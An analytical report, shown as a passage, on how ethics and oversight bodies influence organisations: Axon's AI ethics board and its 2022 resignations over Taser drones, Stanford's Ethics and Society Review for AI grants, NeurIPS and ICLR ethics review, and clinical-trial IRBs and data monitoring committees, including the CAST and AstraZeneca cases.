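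This explanation fits the health reviewers less well, because Google let them go even though they were competent, worked within a small budget and produced useful criticism. Lack of power can't be the whole reason either, because the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI Futures Council only advise, and Google has kept both. Among the bodies without a veto, only the internal ones lasted. This suggests that Google wanted to keep control, as does its refusal to give DeepMind the independent structure its founders wanted.

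Six bodies are too few to settle the matter, and Google reorganises so often that some of them may have ended simply because their sponsor changed jobs. The fate of the Responsible Innovation group shows that this can happen to internal reviewers too. Control also can't explain what every technology company does, since Meta has kept its Oversight Board. However, that board rules on individual posts, and a company gives up much less when it loses an argument about a post than when it loses one about its best model.

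Google's records from 2018 would help distinguish between the explanations. If managers decided to close the health panel because of its second report, that would support the control explanation, while a decision made months earlier as part of planning Google Health would weaken it. If Google blamed bad design when it looked for a replacement in 2019, there should be drafts of a better council with a different way of choosing members. Google has announced no comparable external council since.

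The clearest test of the control explanation would be for Google to give an external body with carefully chosen members the right to approve releases. If that body blocked an important model and Google still kept it, with the same members and powers, that would be strong evidence against the explanation. An easier test would be for Google to publish how often its internal Launch Review forum has refused or delayed a model, and whether the people who voted to do so were still on the forum a year later.

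## Axon: an ethics board for police technology

Axon, an American company, makes Taser stun weapons and is the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. It doesn't build frontier models, but from 2018 to 2022 it had an outside ethics board. The board's work is far easier to follow than that of Google's councils because the board published its advice and reasons, its members disclosed the result of a contested vote, and Axon responded in public.

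### How the board worked

Axon (2018) announced the board in April 2018, promising that it would pay particular attention to how AI affects communities. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (Axon AI Ethics Board, 2019) is the fullest account of how the board worked. By then the board had eleven members, including technologists, lawyers and people with police experience. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, later chaired it. He also directs the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at the university that staffed the board and drafted its reports.

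Axon picked the first members, who suggested others for the whole board to ratify. Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, some because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements. On the day of the first meeting, more than 40 advocacy groups warned the board in an open letter that its work would have no legitimacy unless it centred on people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. The groups also wanted the board to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical, whatever the safeguards.

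Members could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity. The Policing Project received $20,000 towards its costs. These sums are probably too small to have influenced many members' votes.

The board saw products that Axon had not announced and sent written questions to its engineers. It reported that Axon had never refused it information. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended the board's two-day meetings. At first Axon's presentations left little time for discussion, and the board once learned of a product only shortly before the meeting about it. Axon then began sending material in advance. One board member served as an ombudsperson to whom Axon's employees could bring concerns.

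The non-disclosure agreements let members discuss a technology once Axon had made it public. If Axon dropped a product during development, members had to keep what they knew confidential. This is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it would normally hide any case in which the board persuaded Axon to abandon a product early, and such cases may have been its best work.

The board's job was to advise, "not to formally approve particular products". But Axon promised in writing that the board could discuss the pros and cons of any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks before its launch.

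### The 2019 advice on face recognition

The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. It considered each possible use in four steps, describing the use, its benefits, its costs, and how the design might improve the balance between them. A use with no clear benefit could fail at the second step.

Members tried this on three cases that they expected to be fairly uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten their licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a short "most wanted" list. All three turned out to be complicated. Identifying drivers on the spot could spare them a trip to the police station, but the board had no good figures on how often police make such trips. Most American warrants are for minor offences, which weakens the case for using the technology to enforce open warrants.

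The board concluded in June 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The software made more mistakes with people of colour than with white people, and more with women than with men. Members also objected to companies quoting a single accuracy figure, because a false match and a missed match do different kinds of harm. In a hypothetical example, cameras scan 100,000 faces, including those of ten wanted people, and the software catches all ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would be 99.9% accurate even though it flagged about 100 innocent people.

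The board asked Axon not to develop face matching for cameras or for Evidence.com, the company's online storage service for police evidence. Smith replied the same day. The Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) presented the reply as an agreement to keep the technology off Axon's products. But Smith wrote only that Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Axon continued its research, which this wording allowed.

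Axon gave up little by agreeing. It had told the board that no employees were working on adding face matching to a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous scanning for a whole shift. It did forgo some possible income. NPR had noted that live face recognition could help Axon sell its software subscriptions (Michigan Public, 2018).

Axon may have given up more to follow some of the board's other advice. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a new tool for collecting data from social media and to promote laws on automated licence plate readers (ALPRs), the subject of the board's second report. The title of the ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market* indicates that the company was considering entering that market at the time. A law would also restrain Axon's competitors,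 so supporting one puts the company at less of a disadvantage than holding back alone.

### The 2022 vote on armed drones

Axon later brought the board Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones. The board considered it for more than a year, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon wanted to run a small trial in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022, the board voted 8–4 to recommend against the trial. Knowing Axon might go ahead anyway, members also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began a public report.

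On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to install in schools and other public places, alongside surveillance cameras that streamed live video. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers. The board had never considered using them to stop mass shootings. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before going public.

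Smith paused the project three days after announcing it, and on 6 June nine of the board's twelve members resigned. (Some accounts put the board's membership at eleven, apparently using the 2019 figure.) Their main complaint was that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had warned the company for years against constant live surveillance, which they expected to harm communities of colour and others already over-policed. They thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and would distract from real solutions. Many of them also thought Axon was exploiting the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo.

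Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned must have supported it or abstained. Opposition to armed drones in general therefore can't explain every resignation. The members had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, as it had done before, but this time it announced a much larger plan without consulting them.

Before the resignations, Smith argued that the public debate on school safety needed to include the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Friedman answered that Smith was "jumping over the head of the board". After the resignations, Smith called it "unfortunate" that members had withdrawn before Axon "had a chance to address their technical questions", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. This reply is weak because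 Axon could have heard the board's questions about schools by calling a meeting before the announcement.

The resignations may have contributed to the pause, since Smith commented on them while explaining it, but he was also facing wide public criticism. In The Hill's *Company dropping plans to equip drones with tasers*, he said Axon needed to learn whether the technology was viable and whether it could meet the public's concerns. He did not promise to abandon the idea. In April 2023 Axon still described "less-lethal" robots as a long-term opportunity, and that July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. The Markup reported that Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by then.

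A right to block only product launches might not have prevented the quarrel. Axon had nothing ready to sell, so Smith could still have announced the drones. The board would have needed a say over when development began or what the company announced.

### The council that replaced it

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Its role is narrower, as Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* makes clear.

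| | AI Ethics Board | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly specialists in technology, law and policing | Community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the US and Britain |
| Leadership | Friedman as chair, with the Policing Project as staff | An Axon executive vice-president, as of 2023 |
| Products covered | In principle, any new AI or police technology with substantial ethical risks | A limited number of early-stage products a year |
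| Publications | Three reports on its work and on particular technologies | None on Axon's site in September 2023; a report on 2023 followed |
| Power | Advice | Advice |

The change in membership partly meets the advocacy groups' 2018 request for people with direct experience of prison and violence. The council has included Devon Simmons, who began college while in prison, and Bertha Purnell, a retired nurse whose son was shot dead. Both know things about policing that a law professor may not. But the new members can help only with products that Axon shows them, and fewer of them than their predecessors have the technical background to question the error rates engineers report.

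Axon still calls the council independent, though one of its own executives led it. The Markup could not interview members or find the council's operating principles. It also found that Axon had removed the old board's reports from its website. Outsiders can still read them because the Policing Project kept copies, which is a practical benefit of having staff from another institution.

### Face recognition returns

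On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras worn by about 50 officers. The software compared the faces the cameras recorded with those of about 7,000 people. Police had flagged most of these people as dangerous or as escape risks, and a separate list covered 724 people with serious warrants. Officers on the street did not learn of matches, and reviewers looked at the results later, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado.

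*Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025) described the 2019 decision as a pause during which laboratory research continued, and said the technology was now much more accurate. It described the trial as research rather than a product launch. Axon would set the software to avoid false matches, even if it then missed some people on the list, and a person would check each match. The paper said Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, but did not say what the council had advised or whether it supported the trial.

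Friedman did not object to trials themselves, but he told the Associated Press that he wanted Axon to first publish its evaluations and let outside experts and elected legislators examine the plan. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," he said.

The old board had set two minimum conditions for using face recognition on body cameras: far greater accuracy, and equal performance across race, sex and other groups. Smith's post discussed accuracy but gave no error rates. Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still make all such systems less accurate for darker-skinned people. A trial is a sensible way to measure this problem, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 advice. But the board had expected to be the one to revisit the question as the technology improved, and by 2025 the board no longer existed.

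The board had also left open whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified, even if it worked perfectly. It based its advice on poor accuracy, which made it easier for Axon to agree and gave the company a reason to return to the technology once accuracy improved. The advocacy groups' outright objection would have been much harder to satisfy, but Axon would probably have rejected it in 2019.

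Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from the board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop". Edmonton's facial recognition trial also put that idea to the test. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reported that Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police needed her approval, but the police maintained that a trial didn't require it and went ahead. A fault later stopped the matching for a week, and the police asked to extend the trial into January. In April 2026 Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

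In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon did not list face recognition among its features. But the extra power is meant for future AI tools as well as current ones, so hardware may be less of an obstacle to face recognition than it was in 2019.

### Cheap advice and expensive advice

Axon accepted the board's advice when it had no face recognition product to give up, but ignored its duty to consult when Smith wanted to act quickly on an idea he cared about. A company probably listens to an advisory board when it has little to lose, but money is only part of what it can lose. The drones were an early concept with no sales at stake. In his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, however, Smith had imagined a Taser drone stopping an attack on a daycare centre, and backing down would have meant giving up a personal project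 when he believed it could save children.

It is also hard to tell how much difference the board made in 2019. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, told the Associated Press that it too had chosen not to use face recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively, citing its own principles, so Axon might have waited even without a board. The withdrawn social media tool could be better evidence of the board's influence, but the members did not disclose how much Axon had spent on it or expected to earn from it.

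Axon is one company with a powerful founder, so its experience can't establish a general rule, especially since the board's members and staff wrote much of the record. Frontier AI companies may respond differently to advice, though they will seldom find it as easy to follow as Axon did in 2019, because a board reviewing a finished model is asking the company to delay something customers already want. A company that wanted better evidence of its board's influence could let members publish, after a few years, a list of the products they had advised against and what happened to each.

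## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: research funding tied to a societal-impact panel

Since 2020, Stanford researchers seeking an AI grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) have had to show a panel of colleagues how they will reduce their project's risks to society. Stanford calls this the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). The projects are much smaller than frontier model development, but the panel reviews every one before it is funded, while the researchers can still change their plans.

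### What an IRB leaves out

American universities have IRBs to protect research participants, but much AI research never undergoes IRB review. The Common Rule, the federal regulation behind IRBs, covers research about human subjects, so a study of an algorithm usually falls outside it. The regulation also exempts many studies reusing personal information that is already public (HHS, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

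Even when an IRB reviews a project, under the same text it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a team were building a sensor that detects stress in office workers, the IRB would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether their data were safe, but it should not ask whether employers might later use the sensor to watch all their staff.

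There is a decent reason for this limit, since almost any research could lead to harm somewhere, and an IRB that could refuse a study over distant consequences could refuse nearly anything. Stanford's *Ethics & Society Review* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) accepts that overreach is a reasonable worry, but argues that somebody still has to consider those consequences. It names as an inspiration the ethics programme at Microsoft's research division, which has taken this wider view since 2013.

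### From statement to grant

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe what could go wrong after the research leaves the laboratory, state a principle that anyone in their field should follow, and commit to something specific in their own design. In one example from the Ethics and Society Review's instructions, the risk is that teachers lose their jobs to better teaching software. The principle is that such software should extend what teachers can do, and the commitment is to a design that needs a teacher's input. The organisers began requiring commitments because early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely.

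HAI first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from another discipline, such as anthropology, history, medicine or philosophy. Each panellist scores the project from 1 to 5 for ethical concern and writes comments. Applicants receive the comments without the panellists' names but don't see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects and decides which teams must reply. Those teams answer in writing or talk to one of the chairs, and their new commitments become part of the statement. The exchange takes one to two weeks.

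HAI releases the money when the process is complete, so the panel can delay a grant but can't refuse one. If the panel and the applicants can't agree, HAI's leaders make the final decision.

The stress sensor was a real proposal, and it illustrates how much the panel asks of researchers. The team had foreseen that repressive governments and oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but had promised little more than to take privacy seriously. The panel wanted specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once a company sold the sensor. Eventually the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel recommended the grant. These explanations may influence other engineers, but employers who want to monitor staff can ignore them.

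The panel is independent of the applicants' projects but not of their university. Panellists' first comments are anonymous partly because they must keep working with the people they criticise. One of the organisers was a dean with authority over some of the researchers and panellists. The first panels also had no members from the communities the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

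### The first-year study

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the kinds of risk in the 35 seed proposals. These were the most common:

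| Kind of risk | Projects where researchers raised it | Projects where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Data or users that don't represent everyone affected | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Leaving affected people out of the design | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists were most useful in identifying harm to particular groups, which researchers often missed. They raised at least one new risk for 26 of the 35 projects, including most of those they passed without asking for a reply, but suggested specific ways to reduce a risk for only six. The panel gave one medical researcher more risks to consider, but the researcher complained that it hadn't helped with the hard part, which was working out how important a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed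 it.

Researchers from 23 of the seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. About 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, but with so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is 37% to 77%.

The review's effect appeared smaller in the interviews. Of 16 researchers, four could name a specific change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six thought the review would affect their work but were at too early a stage to say how. Five saw no effect on their design. The last had already collected the data the panel was asking about, so it was too late to change anything.

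The study had no control group, and nobody had recorded the researchers' views beforehand. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the ethics review, so they were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The survey went only to people whose projects HAI wanted to fund and the panel later supported, which left out anyone with a serious grievance. Outsiders conducted the interviews, but the people who ran the ESR designed and published the study.

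Even a perfect survey would have measured only opinions and revised plans. The harms that worry the panel might appear years later, in a product made by a company that had only read the paper, and it would be very hard to show that a commitment from 2020 had prevented one. HAI could run a more practical test by sending a random half of its approved proposals to the panel, funding the rest directly, and asking readers who didn't know which proposals the panel had reviewed to compare the resulting papers. At about 25 grants a year, a clear answer would take several years.

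### Growth since 2021

By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. Stanford HAI (2024) reported to the National Science Foundation that bias had come up in 80% of HAI's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. In the first year, researchers or panellists had raised misuse in about half of the seed projects. Concern about misuse may well have grown, but the panel had also begun giving applicants a list of common risks that included misuse, which would lead more of them to mention it.

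One of these later projects was much closer to the dangers that frontier AI companies track. The researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that the same algorithm could help someone design a poison. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. They returned to the panel, which started work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel prompted this useful technical work even though it can only ask questions, and the researchers' willingness helped.

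Stanford HAI did not report how many of the 160 proposals, if any, the panel recommended against. It also did not repeat the 2021 survey or compare reviewed projects with unreviewed ones.

Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and still requires the same one-page statement. It also lists the panel's recommendation among seven selection criteria, so a bad review could in principle lead to a rejection.

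Adoption elsewhere is harder to establish. Stanford University (2023) said that other Stanford programmes were exploring the ESR and that several major technology companies were using it as a model, but did not name the companies. The European Union has also made research funding conditional on ethics review, on a far larger scale. Applicants to its Horizon 2020 research programme completed an ethics checklist, and at least two independent experts screened proposals that raised ethical issues before they received funding, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*.

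### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviews the ethics of research later, once the work is finished and submitted for publication. It introduced the process in 2020 and has been able to reject papers on ethical grounds alone since 2021 (*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*, 2022). Technical reviewers flag papers that worry them, ethics reviewers advise on those papers, and the programme committee makes every decision. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the process is not disciplinary or punitive and that rejections are rare.

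The best figures come from 2021, when NeurIPS reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 papers for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that the conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors address ethical problems, and all eight papers met the condition. The conference rejected one paper because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. If a panel had reviewed that project at the proposal stage, they might have had time to make them.

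That year's conference also measured how often its reviewers agreed, which few ethics bodies have done. It gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they both flagged only three of the same papers. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Still, a paper flagged by one had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) attributes the disagreement to reviewers' uncertainty about what they should flag.

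The ethics specialists agreed more often. When two of them reviewed the same paper, both saw an ethical issue in 39% of cases, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed in about a quarter. These figures give a correlation of roughly 0.5 between two reviewers' verdicts. That matches the middle case in the earlier arithmetic on second reviewers, but the comparison is loose because that formula concerns faults both reviewers miss, and here nobody knows which verdict was right.

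Conference organisers have since tried to make flagging more consistent. In 2022 technical reviewers ticked the ethics box on 115 main-track papers without choosing a category. The organisers checked these papers by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*). They also searched for words such as "surveillance" to find papers that reviewers should have flagged. From 2023 main-track reviewers had to choose a category. That year reviewers in the main and datasets tracks flagged 502 papers, and 396 people volunteered to review them (NeurIPS, 2023).

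The ESR avoids the flagging problem because its panel reads every proposal HAI wants to fund. But its panellists may disagree just as much about what they read. Bernstein and colleagues thought two panels would probably be similarly concerned about the same proposal, but said they had not tested whether the panels would raise the same issues.

A late review can also fail to change the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied ICLR, a similar conference that publishes its reviews even of rejected papers. They found 446 papers that reviewers had flagged and that were released elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn. The authors had done nothing visible about the concern in 217 of these papers, and in another 153 they had mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new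 safety tests or restrictions on data. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection.

This is good evidence that a conference loses its influence once it has rejected a paper, but it probably makes the reviews look less useful than they are. If ICLR's reviewers flag as many harmless papers as NeurIPS's reviewers do, many authors were right to leave their methods alone. The study also leaves out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the 17% with the 58% of Stanford researchers who felt the ESR had influenced them would be unfair, because the first figure comes from comparing papers and the second from asking people. A closer comparison is with the four of 16 interviewees who could name a change, since that 25% is not far from 17%.

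Nishi and colleagues recommend that researchers make an ethics submission before the full paper and disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit to a new conference. The early submission would bring conferences closer to Stanford's approach. Disclosure would address a weakness that Stanford shares, since a researcher who dislikes the panel's conditions can look for another funder.

### Whether the lever would work in a company

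Frontier AI companies fund their own research, but each team still needs approval for staff and computing power. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach an ethics review to requests for new employees or interns. Reviewing requests for computing power would probably give a panel more influence, because no team can train a large model without it. If a panel had reviewed the request to train the flaw-finding model imagined earlier, it could have asked what would happen to small hospitals that patch slowly, while the company could still budget for their repairs.

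Tying funding to a panel's approval would work on an AI company's research teams but not on the executives above them. HAI has no product to release and loses almost nothing if a $75,000 grant starts two weeks late, so its leaders have little reason to overrule the panel. An AI company's chief executive may have chosen the project and promised it to investors. A panel that objected would then be in much the same position as Axon's ethics board was over the drones, unless its right of approval was written into a document the chief executive couldn't change.

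Timing the review is also harder for a general-purpose model. Researchers proposing a stress sensor can state what it is for, and a historian or a doctor can imagine who might misuse it. Developers often learn what a frontier model can do only by training it, so a statement written beforehand would be partly guesswork. The company would have to repeat the review as it learned more, perhaps at the same stages as OpenAI's safety reviews. Stanford's organisers planned a light version, in which researchers would report once a year on whether their project's risks had changed.

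An outside funder could make an AI company's funding conditional on an ESR-style review. Investors are badly placed to do this because they usually gain from an early release. Governments are better placed. California, for example, could require such a review from anyone who wants time on the public computing cluster it is planning. That would reach universities and start-ups, but not the largest AI companies, which have their own data centres and wouldn't need to apply.

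## Clinical trials: ethics committees and data monitoring committees

A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, usually by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing them with others who get a placebo or the standard treatment. In large American trials, two bodies often share oversight. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), decides before the trial starts whether its aims, risks and consent form are acceptable. A data monitoring committee then reviews the results as they accumulate and can recommend stopping the trial. Medicine has worked roughly this way since the late 1960s, so there is far more evidence about these bodies than about any AI committee, but little of it concerns whether IRBs protect participants.

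### What each body does

To approve a study, an IRB must be satisfied that researchers have kept the risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to participants and the value of the knowledge, and that people will give informed consent. It doesn't consider long-range effects on society, which Stanford's panel tries to address. University officials can cancel a study that their IRB has approved but can't approve one it has rejected, so the IRB has a much stronger approval right than most of the bodies described so far.

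The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires an IRB to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. The matching rule for drug and device trials, in the government's online eCFR, requires at least one member whose main concerns are scientific and at least one whose main concerns are not. At least one member must also have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family.

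Data monitoring committees came later and have a weaker legal basis. In 1967, advisers to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, recommended a formal committee to review results during a trial. They argued that people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices in the United States, requires such a committee only for emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients, but strongly recommends one when participants risk death or serious illness.

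The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), still listed as a draft in July 2026, gives the fullest account of how a committee should work. The sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) and any steering committee normally appoint the members. The sponsor should check for financial conflicts of interest and for intellectual ones, which usually rule out people with well-known strong views on the treatment. An AI company that applied the rule on intellectual conflicts strictly would struggle to find reviewers, because most people who understand frontier models have strong views about them. The FDA warns of a similar problem in medicine, where too rigid a definition of independence could exclude the most knowledgeable researchers.

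| | IRB | Data monitoring committee |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before the trial, then usually at least once a year | At planned points during the trial |
| Members | At least five, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Mostly doctors in the field, with a statistician; an ethicist for trials with unusually high risks |
| Conflicts of interest | A member with a stake in a project can give information but not review it | Members have no ongoing financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee |
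| What it sees | The plan, the consent form and, later, results for all participants combined | Results for each group separately |
| Power | Approves, requires changes or refuses | Recommends that the trial continue, change or stop |
| Line of report | Tells the researchers and their institution; federal agencies can inspect it | Advises the sponsor or its steering committee; researchers or the sponsor inform IRBs and, where the rules require, the FDA |

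The row on what each body sees matters most. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The sponsor shouldn't know how the groups compare either, because a company that learned its drug was doing badly might change the trial to favor it. The FDA considers results broken down by group to be unblinded even if the groups are labelled only A and B. A statistician who has no role in running the trial therefore prepares the comparison and presents it to the data monitoring committee in a closed session. The committee often tells the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed.

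If a drug is killing people who were already likely to die, the data monitoring committee may be the only group able to notice. But it can't stop the trial itself, because the sponsor makes the final decision.

### How often to look

A committee that looks at the results several times needs stricter rules than one that looks once. Suppose a drug does nothing. By chance, the two groups will still differ a little, and at the conventional 5% level one trial in 20 will show a difference large enough to look real. If the committee looks five times at evenly spaced points and stops the first time the difference passes that level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. (It would be 23% if the looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data.)

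Statisticians measure the difference between groups as a z-score, the size of the difference divided by the amount of variation to expect from chance. At the 5% level, a single look needs a z-score of 1.96. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and comes down as data accumulate. With five looks, the score needed at look number k is

2.04 × √(5/k)

which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. To see what this means in deaths, take an imaginary trial with two equal groups, in which the committee looks after every 40 deaths and the trial ends after 200. The z-score is then roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total.

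| Look | Deaths so far | z-score needed | Smallest split that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 35 against 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 55 against 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 75 against 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 95 against 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 115 against 85 |

Under the ordinary 5% rule, 27 deaths against 13 would have been enough to stop the trial at the first look. By the last look, the stricter rule requires only a slightly larger difference than the ordinary rule, which would need 114 deaths against 86.

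Choosing the stopping boundary requires a judgement about what is acceptable, as well as statistics. If the drug works, each month spent gathering more evidence leaves the placebo group without it, but stopping too early may lead doctors to use a useless drug for years. The FDA advises committees to demand less proof of harm than of benefit in most cases, which is also an ethical choice. Sponsors and committees should settle these rules in a written charter, ideally before anyone enrols, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

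A committee can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. Stopping for this reason risks abandoning a treatment that works.

### The heart-drug trial of 1989

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats they don't notice, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. In the 1980s, doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress these extra beats. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether this saved lives.

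The trial first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether any of them suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats, which was how doctors judged whether the drugs worked. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered this phase, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to continue on the drug or switch to a placebo.

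The trial's monitoring board reviewed the interim data on 11 April 1989. A contemporary editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, says the results surprised the board. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The trial stopped both drugs that month.

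The difference in total deaths gives a z-score of about 3.9, which would cross the boundary at the second look of the five-look scheme above, but not at the first. A board that required as much proof of harm as of benefit might have let the trial continue, depending on how many deaths it had planned for, and more patients would have died. That risk is a good practical reason for the FDA's lower standard for harm.

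NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, by the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about five additional deaths per hundred people treated. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should not use either drug in such patients and should abandon treatments designed solely to suppress the extra beats.

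An individual doctor could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. With 25 patients on a drug and 25 on placebo, all with damaged hearts, a doctor would have expected about two deaths in the first group and one in the second. An IRB could not have noticed them either, because it had to judge the risks from what cardiologists believed before the trial, and many of them believed that the patients on placebo were at a disadvantage.

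The researchers continued with moricizine in a second trial, which also ended early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* reports that patients had too many cardiac deaths during their first two weeks on the drug, and that there was little chance of showing a long-term benefit. The strong evidence against the first two drugs had not settled the question for moricizine, although all three had a similar purpose.

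### The AstraZeneca dispute

The CAST board found a danger in the data, but monitoring boards can also catch a sponsor describing its data too favourably, as one did in 2021. On 22 March that year, the drug company AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases recorded up to mid-February.

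The trial's board, which had seen more recent cases, wrote to the company and the government agencies backing the trial. It said that the true figure was probably between 69% and 74%, and that the company had published the most favourable number instead of the most complete one. Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, another part of the NIH, publicly reported the board's concern that the announcement "may have included outdated information". Two days later AstraZeneca published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The researchers later reported 74% in a journal article.

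The vaccine worked well by any of these numbers, and AstraZeneca said its first announcement had followed a planned interim analysis. Some scientists thought the public rebuke damaged confidence in the vaccine more than a gap of a few percentage points justified. But the board could correct the company within a day because it had the complete results and a government institute was willing to publicise its objection. The NIH had organised the board to oversee several government-backed vaccine trials, so AstraZeneca had not appointed its members.

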